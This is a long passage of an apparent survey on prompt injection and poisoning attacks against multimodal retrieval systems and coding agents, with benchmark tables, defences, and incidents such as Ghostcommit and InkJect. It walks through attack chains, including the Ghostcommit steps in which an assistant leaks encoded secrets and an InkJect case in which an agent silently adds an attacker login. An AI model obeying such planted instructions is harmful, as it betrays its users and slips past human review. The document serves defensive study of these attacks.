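Balakrishnan, Mendapara and Garg (2026), in *Reading Between the Pixels*, found a similar effect of type size with 1,000 jailbreak prompts. At the smallest size, success rates for prompts shown as images ranged from 0.3% for GPT-4o to 23.9% for a small Qwen model. The rates rose quickly once the text was legible, then levelled off. Rotating the image by 30 degrees roughly halved the rate for Mistral-Large-3, from 74.5% to 37.7%, but left GPT-4o's unchanged at about 6%. The paper describes Claude Sonnet 4.5 as less affected by rotation, but its table shows a fall of more than half, from 18.0% to 8.3%. A crooked scan might therefore protect some generators but not others.

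An attacker can also try more than once. Liu and colleagues prepared 16 versions of each command, ranked them on 30 sources and tried them in that order on 60 others. They counted a source as attacked if any version up to that point had succeeded. With one attempt, the success rate of appending against Qwen was 37 points lower in images than in text. After eight attempts, the difference was 3 points, and formatting succeeded on every source in both images and text. Gemini followed the same pattern for these two operations, but it remained resistant to replacement in images. GPT-5-nano remained much harder to attack through images.

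This makes a single failed command weaker evidence that the model is safe. A supplier who sends eight bulletins over a year gets eight attempts, although each bulletin must also rank high enough in the search to reach the generator.

### Reading a command without following it

A model may fail to follow a command in a retrieved image because it can't read the text, or because it reads the command but answers the user's question instead. An operator needs to know which, since protection that depends on poor reading would disappear if the model's vision improved.

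Liu and colleagues asked three models to transcribe the inserted passage, then separately to identify the operation and the exact text it requested. They compared the results with how often the models obeyed the command when answering the original question. The table covers only page images.

| Model and operation | Transcribed | Identified | Carried out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-8B, append | 66.9% | 6.7% | 0.0% |
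| Qwen3-VL-8B, format | 72.0% | 24.4% | 2.2% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B, replace | 75.6% | 48.9% | 76.7% |
| GPT-5-nano, append | 51.8% | 64.4% | 0.0% |
| GPT-5-nano, format | 54.4% | 55.4% | 0.0% |
| GPT-5-nano, replace | 36.6% | 85.6% | 2.2% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, append | 91.1% | 91.1% | 37.8% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, format | 97.8% | 93.3% | 57.8% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, replace | 95.6% | 98.9% | 0.0% |

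Gemini's results for replacement commands are the clearest. It could transcribe and identify nearly every command but carried out none. Low scores are harder to interpret, because a model can fail a transcription test by obeying the command instead of copying it out. Qwen did this in 89 of 90 cases when Liu and colleagues asked it to transcribe replacement commands supplied as text.

Another test used OCR to turn the page images back into text and left the OCR errors in. Qwen followed 71.0% of the append and format commands in the original text, 41.8% in the OCR text and 1.1% in the page images.

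If the water company gives the generator OCR text, it can filter that text first. But if the filter misses the supplier's line, the generator is much more likely to follow it than if it had received the page image.

The user's own instructions also affect whether a model obeys a retrieved source. When the user's message permitted the operation requested in the source, Gemini carried it out in every trial, whether the source was text or an image. Qwen also obeyed images much more often, although the pages had not changed. A technician who types "do what the service bulletin says" might therefore remove much of the protection without realising it.

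### Where Qwen keeps the command

Qwen's weights are public, so Liu and colleagues could examine how it represents a command internally. They ran the model on a page containing a command and on a matching page containing a neutral description of the same length. They recorded the difference between the model's internal states at the position of the command or description, then added that difference while the model processed the neutral page.

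Qwen then carried out operations for which the page contained no written instructions. Neither random changes of the same size nor adding the same difference elsewhere in the source had this effect. The method worked for text and images but was weaker for images.

To find out why, the researchers kept the rest of the model's processing from using the states at the command's position. This experiment used 48 sources and commands that asked for a particular code. The table shows how often Qwen still produced the right code in the right form.

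| What was blocked | Append, text | Format, text | Append, image | Format, image |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 90.6% | 83.3% | 53.1% | 79.2% |
| The command's position | 0.0% | 0.0% | 46.9% | 76.0% |
| The whole page with the command | not tested | not tested | 0.0% | 0.0% |

A text command stopped working when the model could no longer use its position. An image command still worked because the vision encoder processes the whole page together and had already spread information about the command to the vectors for other areas. When the researchers also replaced those vectors with ones from a clean page, the image command stopped working too.

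If a detector finds a suspicious line on a page, masking only the matching vectors inside the model may therefore not be enough. It is safer to cover the line in the picture before the vision encoder processes it. So far, this evidence comes from one model with 8 billion parameters.

### Converting text to images as a defence

*Render Before Reading* (Zhang, Baroian and colleagues, 2026) uses the weakness of image commands in a defence called Pictionary. It converts all untrusted text into pictures of that text before the model receives it, but leaves the system prompt and the user's question as text.

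The idea is based on how developers train models to follow instructions. They mostly use written requests paired with good responses, while images appear as material to describe or answer questions about. In a preliminary test, six models almost always followed a single harmless instruction, whether it came as text or as an image. When a text instruction and an image instruction conflicted, the models followed the text 2 to 300 times as often as the image.

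The researchers evaluated the defence on ten models. One of their benchmarks, AgentDojo, simulates an assistant that uses tools for tasks such as banking and office work, and plants commands in the text those tools return. They started with seven fixed attack texts. For six of the models, they then pooled attacks from two automated methods and from seven paid experts, who spent 144 hours looking for weaknesses. The pooled test covered only banking tasks and counted a case as compromised if any attack succeeded.

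| Model | Fixed attacks, text | Fixed attacks, image | Pooled attacks, text | Pooled attacks, image |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 0.0% | 0.0% | 14.3% | 11.9% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 1.5% | 0.8% | 97.6% | 9.5% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.8% | 0.0% | 19.0% | 16.7% |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 29.2% | 7.7% | 83.3% | 31.0% |
| Kimi-K2.6 | 50.8% | 12.3% | 77.8% | 40.0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | 90.0% | 49.2% | 100.0% | 97.8% |

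Pictionary helped Claude Haiku 4.5 most. The Haiku test used a system prompt that told the model not to ask for clarification, because otherwise it often postponed doubtful payments. Pictionary barely helped Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite against the pooled attacks. For Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5, the reduction was one test case each. These two models already resisted most text attacks, and the attacks that got through usually worked as images too.

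When the researchers converted the text to speech, attack success also fell. On a separate set of document tasks, it dropped from 27.3% to 1.3% on one audio model and from 50.5% to 15.8% on another. The protection therefore isn't specific to images.

Further experiments support the training explanation, though not conclusively. A 9-billion-parameter Qwen model obeyed 2.4% of text attacks before instruction training and 69.0% after it, while its rate for image attacks rose only from 0% to 4.8%. But one of the four models without instruction training already obeyed text far more often than images, so this training can't be the only cause of the gap.

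Zhang and colleagues also trained three models on harmless instructions presented as images. The success rate of image attacks rose by 13 to 19 points, although the training data contained no attacks. They did not compare this with extra training on text instructions, which might also have made the models more obedient. Still, models that learn to act on screenshots or handwritten requests could lose some of their resistance to commands in retrieved pages.

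The defence reduced success at software repair, which needs exact copying, by 9 to 10 points for two of three models. Claude Haiku 4.5 correctly transcribed only 92.7% of the strings that contained digits or formed part of an email or web address. Many of the errors were in long numbers, so a short torque value is probably safer than a long part number. Processing costs rose by 26% to 55% in the workloads measured.

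Liu and colleagues found another drawback of using page images when they asked questions that required combining two passages. Qwen scored only 62% as high with images as with text, although images had barely lowered its score on the original questions. Haiku, Gemini and GLM did no worse with images on the two-passage questions.

Pictionary could protect the water company's typed service notes, but not scanned bulletins, which are already images. Zhang and colleagues explicitly exclude such material. For a visual document retrieval system, the image columns in the table are closer to the baseline risk than to the risk after adding a defence.

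### Why images can still be the easier channel

Many security researchers nevertheless think models are easier to attack with images than with text. In 2023, Bailey and colleagues concluded that images were the stronger attack, because optimised images outperformed optimised text in most of their tests. Their comparison assumed full access to the model and used an early text-attack method.

A more lasting reason is that safeguards often examine only text. NVIDIA's *Securing Agentic AI* shows models solving picture puzzles whose symbols together stand for a computer command. The pictures contain no words for character recognition to extract or keyword filters to match. NVIDIA reports no success rates, so the demonstrations show that such attacks are possible but not how often they work.

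Safety training can have the same blind spot. Balakrishnan and colleagues cite earlier work in which presenting harmful requests with images raised compliance from 5% to 77%. In their own tests, text was much more effective than images on two of four models. GPT-4o complied with 35.6% of harmful prompts as text and at most 7.7% as images, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 with 46.6% and at most 21.6%. Qwen's rates were almost equal, at 48.9% for text and 48.2% for images, while Mistral's were 85.0% and 75.5%. The user's message told the models to follow the instructions in the image, so the tests measured whether models refuse harmful requests, not whether they obey commands hidden from the user.

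Zhang and colleagues point out that refusing a harmful request and following an instruction are separate behaviours. Both can be weaker when the request or instruction comes in an image. Weaker refusals help a user who wants forbidden content, but weaker instruction-following makes a command planted by the image's supplier less likely to work.

Filters add another step. Once the retriever has returned a planted page,

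P(command works) = P(command passes the filters) × P(model obeys it)

Liu and colleagues' results show how many text commands a filter must block before an attacker does better with images. Suppose the filter checks text commands but no image commands, and the commands it misses are as effective as the rest. Gemini followed 94.0% of append commands in text and 47.3% in images, so images would work better once the filter blocked about half of the text commands. For Qwen, the threshold is 21% for replacing the answer and 93% for appending to it. GPT-5-nano never appended the marker from an image, so no text filter would make images the better choice for that attack.

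An operator who improves a text filter without checking images may therefore redirect attackers to pictures, even though the model obeys pictures less often.

### When a retriever has to find the page

Liu and colleagues gave the models the documents directly, and Zhang and colleagues did the same through attachments or tool results. Neither group searched a knowledge base with image embeddings, so their success rates estimate only the generation condition. Retrieval could change those rates as well as reduce the overall attack success rate.

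Putting the command on its own page worked very well on Qwen, but a page-by-page index stores that page as a separate item, so the technician's question might retrieve the torque table without the command. A system that retrieves whole documents would supply both.

A command on the same page as the torque table affects the page's embedding. Balakrishnan and colleagues measured the distance between the embedding of a prompt and the embedding of a picture of that prompt. As the text became more legible, the distance fell and attacks succeeded more often, with correlations between distance and success rate of −0.71 to −0.93 across type sizes. But moving a page's embedding closer to a command to recommend spare parts doesn't necessarily move it closer to a question about bolt torque. Large or repeated commands could therefore make the attack more likely to work if the bulletin is retrieved, but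 make the bulletin harder to retrieve. The effect on retrieval is probably larger with one vector per page than with late interaction.

The other retrieved pages may also affect whether the model obeys. In Shereen and colleagues' experiments, adding four pages eliminated an optimised image's effect on the answer. A printed command may be more robust because it doesn't depend on a precise pattern of pixels, but testing this would require running the whole pipeline with real questions and several retrieved pages.

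## Retrieved images that give false evidence

A generator is supposed to change its answer when the retriever supplies a relevant picture. Liang and colleagues asked six vision-language models 1,260 questions about visible details, such as the colour of the downspouts on a pub in Chester. On average, the models answered 49.3% correctly from memory and 83.6% correctly when given a photograph that showed the answer. This reliance on photographs also leads to wrong answers when someone has altered them.

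Filters for instructions don't catch false visual evidence. An operator might make the generator rely less on retrieved images, but it could then reject genuine updates, and operators add a knowledge base partly to supply facts that are newer than the model's training data. If the manufacturer of the P-40 really raised the torque from 45 to 85 newton metres, the technician would need the new value, but the genuine revised page could look identical to a forged one.

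Published attacks put the false claim in text written to go with a planted picture, in the metadata of a genuine picture, or in the picture alone. The claim's location determines which systems are vulnerable, because some systems pass both the picture and the text to the generator, while others use the text only for search.

### False claims in the accompanying text

In *MM-PoisonRAG*, Ha, Zhan and colleagues (2025) attacked a system whose knowledge base holds pairs of images and captions. For each question, they chose a wrong answer, had a language model write a caption that implied it, and had an image generator draw a matching picture. For the question "What colour is the Eiffel Tower?", the planted pair might show and describe the tower in red evening light. In a stronger version, the attacker also uses full access to the retriever to make small pixel changes that bring the picture's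 embedding closer to the question's.

The researchers used two sets of questions, MultimodalQA and WebQA. The knowledge base had 229 pairs for MultimodalQA and 2,115 for WebQA, and both included the true evidence. The table shows results with CLIP as the retriever, LLaVA as the generator and no reranker.

| Questions | Attacker's access | True pairs retrieved | Planted pairs retrieved | Attacker's answer given |
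|---|---|---|---|---|
| MultimodalQA | None | 53.6% | 36.0% | 22.4% |
| MultimodalQA | Retriever | 8.8% | 88.8% | 56.8% |
| WebQA | None | 50.5% | 58.1% | 19.4% |
| WebQA | Retriever | 10.9% | 99.8% | 23.0% |

On WebQA, the generator received two pairs for each question. Ha and colleagues attribute the attack's low success there to the generator receiving true evidence alongside the false. This can't explain the last row, where the generator received few true pairs but still gave the attacker's answer only 23.0% of the time. LLaVA answered only about a quarter of the WebQA questions correctly even before the attack, so it probably made poor use of any evidence, true or false.

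Reranking did not reliably help. When the attacker had no access and LLaVA reranked the results using both pictures and captions, the planted pair reached the generator for 55.2% of MultimodalQA questions instead of 36.0%. The planted captions answer the question directly, which probably makes them look more relevant than ordinary captions. Ha and colleagues report in the 2026 version of the study that the same planted pairs work on four retrievers without further optimisation.

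Two other attacks also use image-text pairs. *PoisonedEye* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) plants one item per target question and extends the method to whole classes of questions. *Poisoned-MRAG* (2025), later retitled *MRAG-Corrupter*, reports success rates of up to 98% with five planted pairs in a collection of 481,782. Liang and colleagues point out that in all of these attacks the false answer comes mostly from the text. An operator can therefore check the text or withhold it from the generator.

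### Genuine pictures with false metadata

A false description can also accompany an unaltered picture. In *Hidden in the Metadata*, Edemacu and Shokri (2026) changed only the captions, tags or other descriptions stored with images. They suggest this is realistic for shopping sites, news archives and scientific image databases, where staff control the images but many people can edit the text. At the water company, a supplier might upload a real photograph of the P-40 and falsely state in its description that the casing bolts should be tightened to 85 newton metres.

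The attack assumes that the retriever combines two similarities:

score = α × (query · image) + (1 − α) × (query · metadata)

The weight α lies between 0 and 1. Suppose α is 0.5, and the supplier's photograph has a similarity of 0.30 to the torque question. If an ordinary description has a similarity of 0.50, the score is 0.40. A description written to match the question might reach 0.80, which raises the score to 0.55 without any change to the photograph. Edemacu and Shokri also required the false description to stay close to the picture in the shared embedding space, so that a program comparing the two would not detect a mismatch.

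The highest success rate was 91.6%, on MultimodalQA with SigLIP as the retriever and BLIP-2 as the generator. But before the attack, SigLIP found the right picture for only 15.2% of the questions, compared with 96.5% for CLIP, so the false description had little competition. With CLIP and the same generator, the attack succeeded 50.0% of the time.

Even those rates may be too high, because the researchers counted a success whenever the generator's answer appeared in the false description, even if the retriever had not returned that description. With SigLIP and BLIP-2 on WebQA, the reported success rate was 25.4%, but the retriever returned the false description for only 11.4% of questions, so some of the matches were probably coincidences.

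Rephrasing the questions only lowered the attack's success rate with CLIP and BLIP-2 on MultimodalQA from 50.0% to 48.5%. Comparing each picture with its description didn't work either, because false descriptions were about as similar to their pictures as true ones. Cosine similarity can confirm that the pump photograph's description is about a P-40, but it can't verify the torque, which isn't visible in the picture.

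### Editing the detail that answers the question

Some applications write their own captions and give the generator only the picture, so an attacker's false text never reaches it. Liang and colleagues designed an attack on these systems, called Vis-Poison, that puts the false information in the picture itself. They start with a real photograph that answers the question and edit only the detail the answer depends on. An image generator asked to draw a blue-chinned sapphire from scratch might produce a generic blue bird, whereas an edited photograph keeps the features of the real species.

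Three components can automatically produce an image that gives false evidence. One model plans the edit, an image editor carries it out, and a model checks whether the new picture supports the false answer.

A caption can easily omit a small edit to an image. A captioning model will probably describe a photograph of a rooster by mentioning the bird and its surroundings. If a user later asks how many toes a rooster has, the generator's answer depends on the feet. The researchers illustrate this difference with attention maps from one small Qwen model. These maps show which parts of a picture most influence the model's output.

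The edits also barely changed the retrieval embeddings. In 98.9% of 180 sampled pairs, the cosine distance (1 minus the cosine similarity) between the original and edited images was below 0.2. For caption embeddings, the figure was 88.3%.

### How often the edited pictures worked

The 1,260 questions came from WebQA and covered nine kinds of edit. For each kind, the researchers chose 70 easy questions, which two models had answered correctly from memory, and 70 hard ones, which both had answered wrongly. They added the edited images to collections of everyday photographs from MSCOCO or Flickr30k. The retriever passed only its top result to the generator.

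The table shows how often the edited image ranked first in MSCOCO collections of different sizes. The first three systems compare the question directly with the images, and the last two compare it with captions written by the named model.

| Retrieval method | 1,000 images | 10,000 images | 30,000 images |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 88.65% | 74.60% | 66.75% |
| SigLIP | 92.62% | 82.14% | 76.75% |
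| Qwen3-VL-Embedding 2B | 94.60% | 88.57% | 84.05% |
| Captions by Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 92.8% | 85.2% | 79.8% |
| Captions by Llama 4 Scout | 81.1% | 65.1% | 57.2% |

Better retrieval made the attack easier. The edited image is about the subject of the question, so a retriever that ranks it first is working correctly. But Shereen and colleagues' universal images were less effective with newer retrievers.

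Once they had the edited image, six models from five developers gave the attacker's answer in 68.1% to 73.1% of cases, depending on the model. Models differ far more in whether they follow commands in page images, so a model's resistance to planted commands may be a poor predictor of whether it will give a false answer based on an altered picture.

Across all generators and retrieval methods, end-to-end success with 30,000 images ranged from 40.16% to 65.40%. The product of the retrieval and generation rates, which was accurate for CLIP, the weakest image retriever, is also close for the strongest. Qwen3-VL-Embedding ranked the edited image first for 84.05% of questions in the MSCOCO collection, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 gave the attacker's answer for 69.5% of the edited images:

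0.8405 × 0.695 = 0.584

Liang and colleagues measured a maximum end-to-end rate of 58.97% for Claude with image embeddings on MSCOCO, which is only about seven questions more than the product predicts. For Flickr30k, the product predicts 61.0%, and the measured maximum was 61.27%.

An operator could therefore estimate the benefit of changing either component alone. For example, if the water company halved the rate at which planted images reach the generator, it would roughly halve the rate of false answers.

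### When the model already knows the answer

A false picture might succeed only because the model has no idea of the true answer. To test this, the researchers first asked each question without a picture, then looked at the questions the model had answered correctly:

override rate = P(attacker's answer with the edited image | correct answer without an image)

The six models averaged 62.4%, and each was above 59%. The average was 69.1% on hard questions and 60.6% on easy ones. Correct answers to hard questions are more likely to be lucky guesses, so 60.6% is probably a better estimate of how often a picture displaces something the model really knows.

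The generator's instructions may have contributed. They called for a brief answer based on the retrieved image, which may have made the model less likely to report a conflict it detected with its own knowledge. Asking the generator to report such conflicts might change the results, but Liang and colleagues did not test this.

For hard questions, the edited photographs were slightly more effective than the originals. The models gave the attacker's answer 76.4% of the time with the edited image, and the correct answer 73.7% of the time with the original. This may be because hard questions often have surprising answers. A false picture that supports the answer a model would otherwise give could then influence its output more than a true picture that contradicts that answer.

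Success also depended on what the edit changed.

| Edit | Detail in an example question | Attacker's answer given |
|---|---|---|
| Colour | Colour of a pub's downspouts | 86.9% |
| Replaced object | What Rembrandt holds in a self-portrait | 83.0% |
| Sign, label or number | Name on a sign in Bourbon Street | 78.6% |
| Surface | Shape of a mark on a mantis's back | 76.3% |
| Person | Number of wrestling medallists with facial hair | 74.0% |
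| Shape | Length of a bird's tail compared with its body | 59.2% |
| Scene | Lighting of an arch at night | 58.7% |
| Count | Whether a coin has an odd or even number of stars | 58.0% |
| Layout | Position of a clock on a station | 53.9% |

The averages give each of the nine kinds of edit equal weight, although some were much easier to produce than others. Weighting each kind by its share of the images that passed the researchers' check would raise the overall rate from 69.8% to about 73%.

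Of the kinds of edit tested, changing a sign, label or number is the closest to changing 45 to 85 in a torque table, and it was one of the more reliable, at 78.6%. However, the test used photographs of scenes and objects, and a scanned manual page contains other words and numbers that might contradict the change. For example, if the page also lists the torque in pound-feet and the attacker forgets to change that figure, the two values won't match.

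Some questions, such as whether a coin has an odd or even number of stars, have only two plausible answers, so the attacker's answer is the wrong one. If a model already gives that answer without a picture, counting it as a success overstates the effect of the edit. Liang and colleagues don't report how often the models gave the attacker's answer before receiving an edited image, so the size of the overstatement is unclear. The override rate can't be inflated this way because it includes only questions the model had answered correctly.

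### Filters and additional pictures

TruFor, a 2023 program that looks for signs of image forgery, was one of two filters tested on 180 edited images. It blocked seven of them (3.89%). The average score was 0.109, far below the default threshold of 0.5, so a slightly lower threshold probably wouldn't catch many more. A detector trained on edits by newer image models might do better.

The other filter checked text. GPT-5.4 wrote a caption for each image, a detector looked for attempts to override the model's instructions, and another model compared the caption with information on the web. The filter blocked 41 of 180 images (22.78%). The web check accepted a caption unless it found clear evidence against it, so if a pump's manual isn't online, the check would probably accept either torque value, even if the caption mentioned one.

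The same text check blocked every sampled item from Zhang and colleagues' PoisonedEye attack, which relies on text containing an instruction. It also often blocked MM-PoisonRAG, whose captions state the false claim openly. The published comparison doesn't include the share of genuine images that each filter would block, which an operator would need to know before using either.

Giving the generator three images instead of one lowered the attack's success from 70.6% to 63.1%. This test used 180 cases in which the edited image had ranked first, so it measured only the effect on generation. The reduction ranged from 3.3 percentage points for a large Qwen model to 11.1 for Llama 4 Maverick.

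Additional pages had a much stronger effect on Shereen and colleagues' optimised images. An edited photograph is more robust because any model that can detect the altered detail can use it, whatever else is in the context. The two extra photographs in Liang and colleagues' test also came from a general collection, so they were unlikely to show the correct answer. A photograph of a different pub, for example, does not contradict the edited colour of the downspouts in Chester.

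Isolating retrieved items from one another, a defence designed for planted text, would have the same limitation if the only relevant item were false.

### What the success rates leave out

The reported rates include only edits that passed the automatic check. The researchers tried one edit for each of 6,046 questions, and 4,416 (73.0%) passed. The reported rates therefore overstate the success rate for an attacker who tries once and can't tell whether the edit worked.

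In a smaller experiment, 134 of 180 edited images passed the check. GPT-5.4 gave the attacker's answer for 73.9% of those 134 and for 60.0% of all 180, so nine of the 46 rejected images still misled it. With a retrieval rate of 84.05%, the end-to-end rate would be about 62% for images that passed the check and about 50% if the edits were not checked.

Whether to count failed edits depends on the attacker. Someone who can inspect the result and try again before uploading would achieve the higher rate. The supplier in the example can easily check by looking at whether the table now shows 85.

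The study also used one model, Gemma 4-31B, to choose the false answers, plan the edits, check the edited images and judge whether the generators had given the attacker's answer. This could have biased the results if Gemma favoured its own earlier decisions. However, as a judge it was given only the question, the attacker's answer and the generator's answer, without the picture, and none of the six generators was a Gemma model.

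The researchers measured how closely Gemma's decisions agreed with people's using Cohen's kappa, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Kappa was 0.89 for judging the attacker's answers and 0.73 for checking the edited images. Gemma's judgments of the answers therefore seem reliable, but people would have disagreed with it more often about the images.

### Competition from the true photograph

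Liang and colleagues took the original photographs from WebQA and added the edited versions to MSCOCO and Flickr30k. The most important omission is that the paper doesn't mention adding the originals as well. MSCOCO contains everyday scenes and is unlikely to include another photograph of the Bull & Stirrup in Chester. For many questions, the edited image was probably the only relevant picture in the collection.

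The retrieval rates therefore measure how often an edited image outranks unrelated photographs, not how often it outranks the photograph it came from. Since the edit preserves most of the picture, the two versions should have similar scores, and either could rank first. If each did so half the time, Claude's predicted end-to-end rate would fall from 58.4% to about 29%. The even split is only an illustration, because edits could systematically raise or lower an image's similarity to the question.

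The *MM-PoisonRAG* results give some idea of the effect of competition. Ha and colleagues' planted pairs ranked first for 36.0% of MultimodalQA questions when the attacker had no access to the retriever and the true pairs were in a knowledge base of only 229. Liang and colleagues' edited images ranked first for 88.65% of questions in a collection of 1,000. Both studies used a version of CLIP, but their attacks and questions also differed, so competition may account for only part of the gap.

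If the system returns several results, the original and the edited version would probably both reach the generator. The test with three images doesn't show which one the generator would rely on, or whether it would point out the disagreement. This case is more relevant to the water company, because its genuine manual page would be in the knowledge base and a forged copy with one changed number would have almost the same embedding. With k = 5, the assistant would probably receive both 45 and 85.

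An insider could avoid this competition by replacing the genuine page instead of adding another. A supplier that introduces a new seal for the P-40 may be the only source of the seal's fitting instructions, so the company would have no other page to check a false value against.

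## What has happened in working assistants and agents

Researchers have gotten coding assistants, AI browsers and several Google products to follow instructions contained in images. In these demonstrations, a text file or a user pointed the model to the image, a user uploaded it, or the program took a screenshot. None of the demonstrations used embedding search, so the image did not have to outrank others to reach the model. They therefore provide little evidence about retrieval.

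### Pictures in software projects

A coding assistant reads a software project's files and changes the program at a developer's request. On 11 July 2026, Sudipta Chattopadhyay and Murali Ediga of the University of Missouri-Kansas City disclosed an attack on such assistants, which they named Ghostcommit. According to NSFOCUS's *AI Security Incident Case*, a summary by a security company, it works as follows:

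1. The attacker proposes a change to the project, known as a pull request. The change adds a picture and a text file of working conventions for coding assistants. The text file refers assistants to the picture, which contains the malicious instructions.
2. The project accepts the change. Human reviewers rarely open pictures, and automated review tools such as Cursor Bugbot and CodeRabbit skip them by default.
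3. Later, a developer asks the assistant for some routine code. The assistant reads the conventions, opens the picture and copies the project's passwords and access keys into the new code in encoded form.
4. The developer publishes the code, and the attacker decodes the secrets. Programs that scan code for leaked passwords don't recognise them.

The second step may not require deceiving anyone. The researchers examined 6,480 pull requests in 300 of the most active public projects and found that 73% of the accepted ones had received no substantive review from a person or a program. (This may overstate an outsider's chances, because project members probably accept many of their own changes without review.)

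The researchers tried eleven combinations of coding tool and model. The table shows nine of them, as summarized by the software company Hyrax (2026).

| Coding tool | Models | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Cursor | Claude Sonnet 4.6, Composer-2, GPT-5.5 | Leaked the secrets with all three |
| Antigravity | Claude Sonnet, Gemini 3.1 Pro, Gemini 3 Flash | Leaked the secrets with all three |
| Claude Code | Claude Sonnet 4.6, Haiku 4.5, Opus 4.7 | Refused with all three |

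In the tests reported in Malwarebytes' *Ghostcommit attack hides malicious AI instructions in images* (2026), the coding tool made more difference than the model. The main evidence is Claude Sonnet, which leaked the secrets in Cursor and Antigravity but read the same picture in Claude Code and refused, on the stated ground that passing on secrets would be inappropriate. A coding tool determines which files are loaded, which conventions are trusted and what safeguards apply, and any of these could account for the difference. Sonnet is the only model in the table that ran in all three tools, so the comparison is narrower than the nine results might suggest.

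The picture had help from the conventions file, which contained an instruction to trust it. Coding tools treat such files as guidance from the project's owners. Liu and colleagues found a similar effect when the user's message permitted an operation requested in a source. A supplier's bulletin retrieved through embedding search would have no such support unless the water company had told its assistant to follow notices in bulletins.

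Chattopadhyay and Ediga reported their findings in *We put the exploit in a picture. The AI code reviewer never opened it.* They also published the demonstration code, so others can check the result. Malwarebytes and NSFOCUS describe the findings but report no tests of their own.

NSFOCUS calls Ghostcommit the first practical attack to combine instructions in images with tampering in the software supply chain. But ten days earlier, DeepKeep (2026), an Israeli company that sells AI security products, had announced a similar attack called InkJect. In InkJect, a user asks a model to build something and points it to a public repository where the attacker has placed a picture containing instructions. In one test, a developer asked for a simple informational web page. The model also added a login system with administrator access for the attacker, without telling the developer.

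DeepKeep reports that the attack worked on GPT-5.2, GPT-5.4 Mini, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Claude Opus 4.5. It says success rates varied between models, but its press release includes no figures or outside confirmation. The company disclosed the problem to OpenAI and Anthropic, but this doesn't show whether either of them reproduced it.

DeepKeep also claims that models obeyed instructions in pictures after recognising and refusing the same kind of attack in text. On average, Liu and colleagues found the reverse. Both findings could be true, because a company demonstrating a vulnerability can choose the cases where the attack works, and safety-trained models may recognise harmful requests less reliably in pictures. Without success rates, we cannot tell how often this happens. The press release also claims that little more than a single academic paper had studied the subject, although Bagdasaryan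 and colleagues and Bailey and colleagues had both done so in 2023.

### Resized uploads and screenshots

A picture can look harmless to the person who uploads it but contain a command by the time the model receives it. Trail of Bits' *Weaponizing image scaling against production AI systems* (2025) demonstrates this with products that shrink large pictures before processing them. When a program shrinks a picture from 4,000 pixels wide to 1,000 and keeps its proportions, it produces one new pixel for every 16 old ones. An attacker can arrange the original pixels so that they look like ordinary texture at full size but form letters in the smaller version.

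Trail of Bits, a security company, used a picture carrying a prompt injection to extract a user's data through Gemini CLI, Google's command-line assistant. The company lists other systems that attackers could exploit, including Vertex AI Studio, Gemini's web and programming interfaces, Google Assistant and the Genspark agent. The evidence comes from the company's own tests, in which the user sends the picture to the assistant.

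The same trick could affect a searchable collection of page images. An employee who opens the supplier's bulletin sees the full-size file, where the words are hidden. The retriever and the generator may receive the file at different resolutions, so the words might be readable only in the generator's copy. They would then not affect the page's ranking, and the attacker could add a command without making the bulletin harder to retrieve.

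Screenshots can also contain text that users don't notice. *Unseeable prompt injections in screenshots*, by the software developer Willison, discusses a 2025 report by Brave's security team on Perplexity's Comet and other AI browsers, which have assistants that can read pages and act for the user. When the assistant works from a screenshot, a command that is invisible to the user can reach the model. Brave concluded that indirect prompt injection is a problem for AI browsers as a category. Brave also makes a browser, so it has a commercial interest in its competitors' weaknesses.

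Brave warned that if a user was signed in to a bank or email account, just asking such a browser to summarise a Reddit post could let an attacker steal money or private data. The warning did not describe an actual theft.

### Success rates for current models

A demonstration needs to work only once, so it doesn't show how often an attack would succeed. Schneier (2026), in *Anthropic’s Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection*, gives benchmark figures for the probability that an attacker using indirect prompt injection succeeds at least once in 15 attempts.

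| Model | Success within 15 attempts |
|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 2.0% |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 2.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 5.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 5.9% |
| Muse Spark | 16.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 20.0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 20.8% |

With a single attempt, the rate was 0.2% for Opus 5 and 0.5% for Opus 4.8. If every attempt on Opus 5 had an independent 0.2% chance of success, the probability of at least one success in 15 would be

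1 − 0.998¹⁵ ≈ 3.0%

The measured rate is 2.0%. For Opus 4.8, the same calculation gives 7.2%, while the measured rate is 5.5%. Repeated attempts therefore help the attacker somewhat less than they would if each attempt were independent, probably because every attempt fails in some situations and the model is weak in a few others. An attacker who finds one of those weak situations could succeed much more often than average.

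These figures don't separate pictures from text, so they can't be used as success rates for a planted page. There is also no fixed conversion between text and picture success rates, because the gap between them varied widely across models in the Pictionary tests.

### How permissions determine the harm

The damage depends on what the application allows the generator to do. *Who Is Prompt-Injecting Coding Agents* (2026), a study of text hidden from readers on the software site GitHub, distinguishes three kinds of AI agent by their permissions:

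- **Code review agents** comment on proposed changes and may approve or reject them. An attacker could use one to get a bad change accepted.
- **Agents in automated workflows** can run commands, often with access to passwords and tokens. An attacker could use one to steal those credentials.
- **Coding agents** change the program itself, so an attacker could use one to insert a back door.

The study concerns text, but permissions matter in the same way when a command comes from a picture. Ghostcommit worked because the assistant could read the file of secrets and write to code that the developer would later publish. Without access to the secrets, the assistant could have followed the same command without leaking them.

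The maintenance assistant only writes answers, so it can cause harm only if someone believes them. If a bulletin makes it recommend the supplier's spare parts, the technician still has to order them. If the company later connects the assistant to its purchasing system, the same sentence could lead the assistant to place the order itself. The model might follow injected instructions no more often than before, but the technician would no longer have a chance to notice the mistake before the order is placed.

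### Copying pictures from a private collection

Some systems answer with a picture. For example, a doctor might submit a scan and ask for a comparable earlier case. The retriever finds the stored scan with the closest embedding, and an image-generating model uses both scans to produce a new picture. In *Walking the Embedding Space*, Jica, Verberne and colleagues (2026) built systems of this kind and tested whether a user could copy the private image collections they retrieve from.

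In the IMMRAG attack, the attacker is the user, who types a harmless request and submits an image containing a faint written instruction to copy the retrieved picture. The attacker knows what field the system covers, such as radiology, but has no access to the models or the stored pictures.

Each query retrieves only one picture, so the attacker has to keep finding new parts of the collection. The method mixes two images pixel by pixel:

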